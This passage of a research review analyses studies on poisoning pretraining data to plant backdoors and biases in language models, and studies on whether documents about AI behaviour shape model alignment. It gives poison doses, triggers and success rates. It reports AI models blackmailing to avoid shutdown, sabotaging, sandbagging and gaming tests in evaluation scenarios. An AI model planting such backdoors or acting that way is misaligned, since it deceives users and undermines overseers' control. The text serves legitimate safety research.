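A backdoor that fires once in a hundred tries therefore scores 27.5%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure is reasonable for the total risk over many encounters, but the last column better shows what happens in a single encounter.

If each try independently had a 10.9% chance of success, the 1.7-billion-parameter model would succeed at least once in 32 tries 97.5% of the time, almost twice the measured figure. Some prompts and training runs must therefore produce many successes while others produce few or none. Measuring success over 32 tries also makes the size trend look flatter, because the largest model's success rate is 7 times the smallest's over 32 tries but about 70 times on a single try.

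The backdoor survived post-training. In the largest model, success over 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2%, because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. The clean fine-tuning therefore made the backdoor usable. The clean models never produced the command, and after post-training the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples that lacked the trigger.

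The evidence is much weaker at low doses. Hu and colleagues' summary gives the 92% figure alongside the claim that the attack still works when poison is 0.0005% of the data, but the two results come from different triggers. The low-dose runs used the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one seed. Success over 32 tries was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the small rise at the lowest dose to noise.

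The lowest dose was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens that were enough to make Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. This dose produced the command on 14 prompts in 1,000, and in only 0.07% of single tries. The measured rate without the trigger was zero, so the trigger had some effect, but the backdoor barely worked. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor in base models, so the weaker result here could be because producing a command is harder than producing gibberish, because of the post-training, or both.

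### Number and percentage again

Hu and colleagues' main runs used the same corpus size for every model, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage of the corpus. The team also made ten single-seed runs in which the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens to 40 billion and 100 billion. The table combines the rare-string runs from that set with the low-dose runs above, and again shows success over 32 tries.

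| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two smaller ones. So although 250 documents reliably planted gibberish, that is too few for this behaviour, at least once post-training is included.

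The bottom row doesn't fit a steady rise with model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also did better here than in any of its three main runs with the same trigger, even though those runs contained about ten times as much poison. Its best result in those runs was 9.4%. Each cell has only one seed, so the most likely explanation is that results with the rare string vary a great deal by chance. The size trend for the ordinary trigger is better supported, because all three of the largest models did better than every smaller one.

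Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200s, or about 1,730 H200-hours, and post-training added roughly 100 more. At the published speeds, pretraining the 39 main models would take about 37,000 H200-hours.

### A planted preference that fades in larger models

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The poison has no trigger. It praises one company at the expense of a rival to shift the model's preference for every user.

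They first estimated whether text posted as comments on ordinary web pages would reach a training corpus at all. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of an open training corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Comments could reach the corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of that corpus's documents. This estimate is based on one crawl and one set of filters, and other developers may filter more strictly. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims about companies.

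Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. They used three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, with poison at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The design implies 75 poisoned models, counting variations in format. For each pair of rivals, they wrote 60 short questions and answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in having the company names swapped. A model's score is how often it gives the attacker's version the higher probability. Clean models scored 51% to 57%. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to the score, before and after clean supervised fine-tuning.

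| Model size | Base model | After fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

These figures are averages over the three pairs of companies, so they don't measure how much repeated runs would differ. The rise from 4% to 14% at the end suggests that any single row may be unreliable, but the overall fall also appears at the two lower poisoning rates. The largest run took only about nine hours on four H100 machines, or roughly 290 GPU-hours if each machine had the usual eight chips.

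The base models also provide a rough test of whether the percentage of poison matters more for beliefs than for rare triggers. At 0.001% poison, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, but the largest had also trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens. Matching models by the number of poisoned tokens removes most of the difference. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on about 270,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At about 2.7 million tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Another pair, at around 560,000 tokens, agrees less closely, with shifts of 16.0 and 11.2 points. The number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the shift better than their percentage even without a trigger, at least in small models tested in the same format as the poison.

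### Why do the two trends point in opposite directions?

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues trained their larger models on more poisoned tokens than their smaller ones, yet the larger models kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of poisoned tokens, and the larger ones misbehaved more.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison, where the effect is strongest, but tested the fine-tuned model in a chat format. Their "share kept" therefore reflects both forgetting and a failure to carry over between formats. Hu and colleagues tested their base models in a format those models had not learned, so there is no meaningful starting value for calculating a share. Their final success rate depends on both how well a model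 learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor survived, and larger models could learn it better without retaining it any better. These differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because the absolute shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' models was also smaller in larger models.

The behaviours also differ in how much clean data counteracts them. Clean pretraining and fine-tuning data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger followed by normal behaviour, whereas anything the model learns about answering questions fairly can weaken a general preference for one company over another. But Zhang and colleagues' belief attack also had no trigger and still survived post-training, so an effect without a trigger won't necessarily fade.

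Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning may also have helped the agent backdoor by teaching the models to issue terminal commands, the skill the backdoor needs. A larger model may learn to connect that skill with what it read in pretraining. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on chat and safety examples, which didn't help the planted preference in a similar way.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, with the ordinary trigger and 4 billion parameters, poison written as prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, while poison written as sample conversations succeeded on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches a belief the model can apply in new situations, while conversations teach a pattern of response that later training overwrites. Their documents also varied widely in subject and style, whereas Graf and colleagues drew on 40 short examples per pair of companies, which must have been repeated many times.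 Such narrow, repetitive poison might not carry over to a new format. Still, even the sample conversations worked slightly better in the largest model than in the smaller ones, so the design of the poison explains the strength of the effect more easily than the direction of its trend with model size.

The two studies' model sizes also barely overlap. Survival could fall with size among very small models and rise again above a billion parameters, but neither study has enough models in the shared range to show this. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted better in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, so poison from pretraining may behave differently.

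To decide between these explanations, researchers could plant both the command backdoor and the company preference in the same base models, using the same number of varied documents for each. They would then apply each group's post-training to a separate copy of every model and measure how often each behaviour appears per try, using the same test format before and after. If larger models showed the preference less and the backdoor more under both kinds of post-training, the type of behaviour would be the cause. If the trend with size instead depended on which post-training the model received, and was the same for both behaviours, the cause would be the post-training. Pretraining models with three seeds at each of Hu and colleagues' three sizes, with a corpus that grows with the model, would take about 6,200 H200-hours at their published speeds.

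### Damage to general quality

Halder and colleagues fitted a power law to the damage that poison does to a model's general quality, and this law also changes with model size. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. Their poisoned examples contained a trigger, but they never measured whether it worked. They also did no post-training, so their results can't show whether a backdoor survives it.

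The measured damage followed C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and the values of a weren't whole numbers. If training had reached the best possible parameters for clean text, damage should grow with the square of ε, because a small change to those parameters in any direction does almost no harm at first. Halder and colleagues show theoretically that fractional exponents can arise when much of what a model has to learn is in rare kinds of text.

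Both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at a given poison rate, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as poison becomes rarer, so the two increases have opposite effects at the tiny rates used for backdoors. The largest model was also trained on about twice as many tokens as the formula used for the other models would give it. Because the fitted values change during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the extra training.

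General quality is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

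## Does adding documents about AI behaviour change how a model behaves?

Graf and colleagues changed a model's preference between two companies by adding text about those companies. Training corpora contain a lot of text about AI systems, from films about murderous computers to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Developers then tell the finished assistant that it is an AI. If the model has learned from that text how AI systems tend to act, it may act the same way.

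### The hypothesis and its early critics

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). The misalignment would be self-fulfilling because text warning of it would help cause it. Turner suggested possible remedies, including the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues had tried and adding text about well-behaved AI systems.

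Fine-tuning experiments had already provided some evidence. A team at Anthropic trained Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude often games tests instead of doing the task properly. This model gamed a difficult task more often than a version trained on articles reporting the opposite.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about an AI system that escapes its makers' control, responded to that experiment in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argued that fine-tuning makes documents much more salient than scattering them through a pretraining corpus, and that even simple post-training on the model's behaviour had sharply reduced the effect. More generally, it said that post-training outweighs pretraining text. Claude was trained on plenty of stories about killer robots, but it mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained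 it to be. The AI Futures Project added that the hypothesis would be good news if true, because developers could then improve a model by giving it a million stories about well-behaved AI systems.

When a commenter suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents, Turner replied that similar evidence already existed and that he was more interested in evidence from adding small amounts of such text to pretraining data. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the phenomenon was still "pretty hypothetical".

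### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues, three of whom work at Geodesic Research in Cambridge, ran the pretraining experiment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Pretraining text | Midtraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens of web text | 50 billion tokens |
| Filtered | The same amount, with most text about AI removed | The same amount, filtered in the same way |
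| Misaligned examples added | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 500 million synthetic tokens |
| Aligned examples added | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens | Unfiltered text plus 500 million synthetic tokens |

The synthetic text made up about 1% of the total for the last two models. For the unfiltered model, the researchers reused the pretraining checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* and ran only the midtraining. That stage included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train all the models on the format of the main test.

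The filter was a list of words and phrases. It rejected any document that mentioned an AI company, a technical term such as "large language model", or a villainous fictional machine such as Skynet. It also rejected any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled by hand, until it caught all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people.

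The researchers wanted to test whether text about AI affects how a model behaves, which would have been harder if much of that text had got through the filter. They therefore accepted many false alarms. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including essays on software, ecology and military matters, and they filled the gap by repeating documents from the remaining data. They don't recommend such a crude filter for commercial training.

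Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the evaluation questions. For each of 2,671 questions about how an AI should act in some situation, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The aligned and misaligned sets each contain 5.5 billion tokens, or about two million per question.

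OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reprints one example each from the aligned and misaligned document sets. The aligned example is a film outline in which an AI that checks another AI's code chooses to be open about what it finds. The misaligned example is a news feature in which an AI in a similar job stays silent about a security flaw. The aligned documents often describe why the wrong choice is tempting before the AI rejects it, so training on them also exposes a model to text about misconduct.

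### The questions

The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model designs the training of its successor. It can either make the successor adopt the developers' goals, at the risk of losing its own preferences, or make the successor loyal to the current model's values while appearing to follow the developers' specification. Other questions offer a chance to avoid shutdown, gain power, flatter a user or deliberately do badly on a test. The misaligned option usually helps with a wide range of goals, so choosing it doesn't depend on the model having a particular goal.

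Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing texts on AI safety. The 2,671 questions with matching synthetic documents came from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and all of *AI 2027*. Another 1,503 came from the ten chapters of a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for these. This held-out set tested whether the models had learned anything beyond the situations in the synthetic documents.

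The researchers put each question to the model in four wordings, with the options in both orders, after a sentence stating that the model is an AI. They recorded how often it preferred the letter of the misaligned option. To check the answer key, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The labels are clear, at least to a strong model. But the second result shows that a model can identify the answer that fits a given role, whatever it would choose itself.

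### Results before post-training

The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned option.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, lowering the misaligned share by 36 points on questions with matching documents and by 34 points on held-out questions. Each model comes from a single run, but differences between seeds are unlikely to explain drops that large. Because the two drops are nearly equal, the model seems to have learned something more general than the right answer to each situation.

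The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is much weaker. Training on five billion tokens about badly behaved AI systems raised the misaligned share by only 6 points on matching questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score of 51% could come from a model that leans towards misconduct or from one that is choosing at random. The researchers found that most prompts led to the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so a strong habit of choosing it is unlikely. A model could still be responding to something irrelevant, such as the length of an option.

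The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is more directly relevant to Turner's worry, because it concerns text that was already on the web. Removing that text lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. One plausible explanation is that a model with little information about how AI systems behave defaults to behaving like a decent person, and that ordinary text about AI weakens this default. However, the filter also removed much unrelated technical writing, and no run removed an equal amount of other text for comparison. The two models were also pretrained in separate projects.

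The filtered model scored better than the unfiltered one on the main test but worse on a personality test. For the personality test, Tice and colleagues again told the base models that they were AI systems, then asked questions designed to measure traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers suggest that the filtered model had not learned well how an AI should act, so its answers were closer to chance. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the model's better score on the main test weaker evidence of better character.

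Filtering can also be combined with adding documents. When aligned examples were added to filtered text, the misaligned share was 4% on both sets, compared with 9% and 6% when they were added to unfiltered text. Most of this small advantage disappeared after post-training. Filtering text about AI would also leave a model less able to help with AI safety research, so developers seem to have little reason to filter if adding documents works.

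### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table covers the questions with matching documents. The last column shows results with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

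| Model | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

After post-training, the model with aligned examples kept most of its advantage over the unfiltered model, scoring about 22 points better without the system prompt and 24 points better with it. It got slightly worse during post-training when tested without the prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in their post-training data, which mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests from users rather than an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

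Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI systems (third row) ended up better than the one with no added documents, by 8 points without the prompt and 13 with it. The held-out questions show the same pattern. Tice and colleagues point to experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, in which some exposure to toxic text made toxic behaviour easier to remove.

This may be right, but the model had started improving before post-training. Its misaligned share fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though misaligned documents still made up 1% of the text. The researchers say no obvious mistake in their set-up explains this. Models that received misaligned documents only near the end of base-model training stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, so timing seems to matter. There was only one run of each kind, so the reversal could also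 be a quirk of this particular model.

The third row also shows that both kinds of document improved the post-trained model, so some of the aligned documents' benefit may come from training on a lot of text about AI systems in difficult situations, however those systems behave. The difference between the two kinds, about 14 points without the system prompt and 12 with it, is a better estimate of the effect of showing the AI behaving well.

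Two other open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned option 17% and 15% of the time without a system prompt, and 8% and 13% with the one about being helpful, honest and harmless. Those scores are close to the ones Tice and colleagues reached by adding aligned documents. The OLMo models differ from theirs in many ways, including stronger general ability, so the scores don't count against their controlled comparison. But they suggest that a developer with a better training process might start well below 35% and have less to gain from adding such documents.

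Tice and colleagues also didn't test post-training data aimed at the same risks. Their results show that aligned documents add some benefit to a fairly ordinary open post-training recipe, but not whether the documents would work better than thousands of example conversations about shutdown, deception and power, or add to their effect.

### What it did to general ability

After post-training, models trained with aligned documents scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model on seven benchmarks. Adding the documents throughout training caused the largest drop, from the unfiltered model's average of 49% to 45%. Tice and colleagues consider this loss minimal and say it doesn't account for their main results.

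The average includes some large drops. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, where the model picks the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, it fell from 66% to 55%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed.

The scores differ between runs in ways that are hard to attribute to the documents. The model trained on filtered text with aligned documents scored 84% on ARC-Easy and 66% on PIQA, but only 24% on school mathematics, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with misaligned documents scored 54% on PIQA. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of the 4-point loss is real. A developer would want to know this before adopting the method, because 4 points is a large loss for a commercial model.

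### Did the models learn to behave, or to answer these questions?

The synthetic documents were based on the test questions, so a good score on those questions is unsurprising. The held-out set rules out the simplest explanation, that the model remembered the right answer to each situation. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, and they share a two-option form and cover the same subjects. A model could do well on both by learning to pick openness over secret advantage whenever a question offers an AI that choice. Neither set tests whether it would act on that rule while carrying out a long task.

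Tice and colleagues accept that two-option questions are simplistic and say that their scores reflect "propensities rather than execution". Models with 6.9 billion parameters can't do the long tasks with software tools that a more realistic test would need. The researchers trained several weak models on different data instead of one or two stronger ones. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the data, but they didn't test its effect on actual conduct.

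The researchers' experiments with fiction suggest that similarity to the questions matters. During midtraining, they replaced the targeted documents with one of two sets of stories. The first set contained 5,219 long pieces (881 million tokens) that added a kind and reliable AI to classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*. The second contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token in the model's vocabulary. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents, even though the first had more tokens than those documents. When the researchers told the model that it was the new character, it did score better than the unfiltered model.

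The researchers suggest that most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions. They also say the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. The personality test results are consistent with that explanation. Aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but had little effect on broader traits such as openness, and post-training removed most of the differences.

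### Further training

Tice and colleagues also tested whether aligned documents protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice and on reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked the models unrelated questions.

All four models became misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents answered that it would impose "absolute censorship" as ruler of the world. So good examples in pretraining did not keep the model aligned after a modest amount of bad fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also chose the misaligned option on the test questions far more often than before. This gives the questions some support,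 because they detected at least one kind of broad misconduct that also appears in free conversation.

In the first version of their paper, published in December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and programming exercises undid the benefits of post-training for two models. The unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents returned to their earlier scores, while the model with aligned documents improved. The researchers presented this as evidence that pretraining provides a deeper kind of alignment.

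When the researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, the pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim, saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the revised version, which used 728 million tokens, every model stayed close to its score at the end of post-training. Both the advantage from aligned documents and the effect of post-training in models without them therefore last through harmless fine-tuning.

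The researchers deserve credit for the withdrawal, which also shows that a clear trend across four single runs can mean nothing. Other figures changed between versions too. A model trained on filtered text, with aligned documents added only in midtraining, chose the misaligned option 35% of the time after post-training in the first version and 20% in the second, which used newly generated documents. In both versions, adding aligned documents worked better overall than filtering, and filtering worked better than no change.

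### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of commercial post-training. OpenAI tested their documents with reinforcement learning in March 2026, in a study led by Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2023 experiments on preference labels. The team started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents, and left a third unchanged.

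All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general ability.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the model given aligned documents doing best and the one given misaligned documents doing worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

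The order did not hold in seven tests of the models' written answers. The tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who is about to replace it. On five of the seven, the model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a set of difficult ethical trade-offs. On every test, both did at least as well as the model with no added documents.

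In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks in which they could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on impossible programming problems. The three models' average results across these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained with aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another.

OpenAI's explanation for the written test results is that any text about AI misconduct makes the subject more salient, so the model learns good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. This fits the odd result for misaligned documents in Tice and colleagues' post-trained models. In both experiments, training on text about AI systems in difficult situations helped somewhat, even when the AI in the text behaved badly.

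The OpenAI result is the best evidence so far on whether good scores on two-option questions carry over to behaviour, and it is discouraging. It doesn't settle the matter for documents spread through pretraining. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many synthetic tokens as Tice and colleagues did in their end-to-end runs, and added them after pretraining. The team says that 340 million tokens may be too few and that adding documents earlier might have a more lasting effect. It also trained only one model of each kind. But 340 million tokens were enough to change answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, so the model did learn something from the documents, though what it learned seems to have been narrow.

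Other documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic text discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on aligned behaviour. They report a substantial fall in misconduct on tasks that the model carries out itself. They also found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had no alignment training after the documents. Perhaps text about good behaviour mainly affects how a model interprets later training examples and does little without them, though the two teams also used different documents and models.

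*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative 2026 essay, suggests that the method could become harmful as models improve, because a model that understands its own situation well might recognise the documents as its developers' inventions and come to distrust them. A reply, which also offers no experiment, argues that the model would need this understanding while reading the documents, or would have to recall them in detail later. It adds that even then, the model would probably have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text and have no reason to single these out.

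### The bill

Tice and colleagues put one complete run, including post-training, at about 20,000 GPU-hours. They trained on 256 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, so a run would take a little over three days. Each chip averaged 449 trillion operations per second, compared with 558 trillion in *Deep Ignorance*. Scaling the 15,632 hours of that run by the difference in speed gives

15,632 × 558 ÷ 449 ≈ 19,400 GPU-hours,

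so slower chips account for nearly all of the gap between the two published figures.

A run costs about $35,000 at the researchers' assumed price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, or about $61,000 at the $3.03 rental price mentioned earlier. The researchers reused the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint instead of doing one of the pretraining runs, so the main comparison needed three new full runs, or about 60,000 GPU-hours and $105,000 at their price. They needed a fourth to test filtering combined with aligned documents throughout training.

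The documents were cheap by comparison. The project used six language models to generate 14.9 million of them, about 11 billion tokens in total. The researchers paid roughly $500 for about a billion tokens from two commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using discounted batch processing. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about $5,500. The other four models were open, and the researchers don't give a separate cost for running them.

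A developer who is going to pretrain a model anyway would therefore spend a few thousand dollars on the aligned documents and do about 1% more training. A researcher comparing two versions of the documents in the same way has to pay for a full pretraining run for each version.

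## How much of the effect can be had without repeating the whole pretraining run?

Few research groups can afford a full training run for every version of their documents, but many could train an existing base model a little further. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents still have an effect when they are added only during this later training. In 2026, several groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, ran similar late-stage experiments on larger models.

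### The same documents at the end of training

Tice and colleagues made two versions of their model by changing the later stages of training. One had the documents added only in midtraining, and the other had a billion tokens of continued pretraining. The table compares the training each new version needs.

| Where the aligned documents went | Synthetic tokens | Training for each new version | Approximate GPU-hours |
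|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout base-model training | 5.5 billion | About 555 billion tokens | 20,000 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 50 billion tokens | 1,800 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 1 billion tokens | 36 |

The last two rows scale the published 20,000 hours by the number of tokens. For continued pretraining, that gives

20,000 × 1 ÷ 550 ≈ 36 GPU-hours,

or about $64 at the researchers' assumed price of $1.75 an hour. This is 0.2% of a full run, provided that somebody has already paid for the base model. Testing the finished assistant costs more than adding the documents, because supervised fine-tuning takes about four billion tokens, or some 145 GPU-hours by the same scaling. Even so, the whole test takes only about 1% of the compute of a full run.

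After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, and the one trained on them during continued pretraining did so 15.2% of the time. The unfiltered model's rate was 35%, so continued pretraining achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two-point gap is too small to show which version is better.

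The later the documents were added, the more they changed the base model's answers, whether they showed aligned or misaligned behaviour. Before post-training, the model with continued pretraining therefore gave a smaller share of misaligned answers than the end-to-end model, though it gave a larger share afterwards. The effect of documents added late may fade faster, but the evidence for this is thin.

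The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The late versions used at most a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and in continued pretraining those tokens made up half the text instead of 1%. To separate timing from quantity, the researchers would have needed a run with the same 500 million tokens spread through all of pretraining.

Both late versions lost slightly less general ability overall than the end-to-end version. They averaged 47% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the end-to-end version and 49% for the unfiltered model. But on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, both scored 47%, down from 53% for the unfiltered model. Chance differences in pretraining can't explain that drop, because the late versions and the unfiltered model share one pretraining checkpoint.

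The cheaper late runs were a good guide to the full run for aligned documents but not for misaligned ones. Misaligned documents added late left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one, whereas in the full run they left it better.

### Resuming a half-trained model

Souly and colleagues took a different shortcut in their Pythia experiments by starting from a half-trained model. Pythia's developers had published the model's parameters and the state of its optimiser, which includes running averages that help determine how much each parameter changes at each training step. A resumed run can therefore follow the original procedure closely.

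To make a poisoned passage for the language-switching backdoor, the researchers inserted a trigger of three Latin words at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They varied the share of poisoned passages in a poisoned batch from 10% to 50%, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. They give the length of these runs as 100 steps in their description of the method but 300 in their results section. A 300-step run covers about 630 million tokens and takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 18 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. One of their 13-billion-parameter runs from scratch needed nearly 800 times as much compute.

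In the resumed runs, as in the runs from scratch, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen, even though the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

The researchers also varied the amount of clean text that came before the poison. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's 143,000-batch training run and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate, with three seeds. After four batches, all three checkpoints had learned the backdoor well. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, the number of batches needed was similar, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

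But the two methods give different numbers of poisoned texts. Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned passages, 16 times the 250 documents that were enough in the runs from scratch. Those passages reached the model in only 4 updates, while the 250 documents were spread over nearly 250. The backdoors also differed, so one method's count can't be substituted for the other's. Resuming training was a good way to check whether the percentage of poison matters, but it couldn't show how many documents an attacker would need to insert into a real corpus.

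The resumed runs also couldn't test the main claim, that this number barely changes as models grow, because they all used one model size. In the checkpoint test, all the clean text came before the poison, whereas a real corpus would also have clean text between and after the poisoned documents.

### Late documents in commercial models

OpenAI's test of Tice and colleagues' documents was also a late-stage experiment. The team trained a model on 340 million tokens of the documents, with no ordinary text mixed in. This changed the model's answers to the original questions but did not consistently change its behavior.

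The scores during reinforcement learning help explain this. On six of the seven tests of written answers, the models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even though none of it was safety training. The improvement was larger than any difference the documents had made. On the original questions, the model trained on misaligned documents first improved and then got worse, while the other two stayed level or slipped slightly. OpenAI also says that text about AI misconduct may make a model better at recognising that it is being tested, which would look like better behaviour in these scores. The team did not control for this.

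Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with few examples of a model using software tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts like the AI systems in stories from its pretraining data. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

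If that is right, better stories should help. The researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants the model to have. They trained a base model on the stories, fine-tuned it on general chat transcripts, and compared it with a model fine-tuned only on the transcripts. The stories significantly reduced misconduct, although they did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. A larger collection, which added documents about the constitution itself, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues report that these gains lasted through reinforcement learning.

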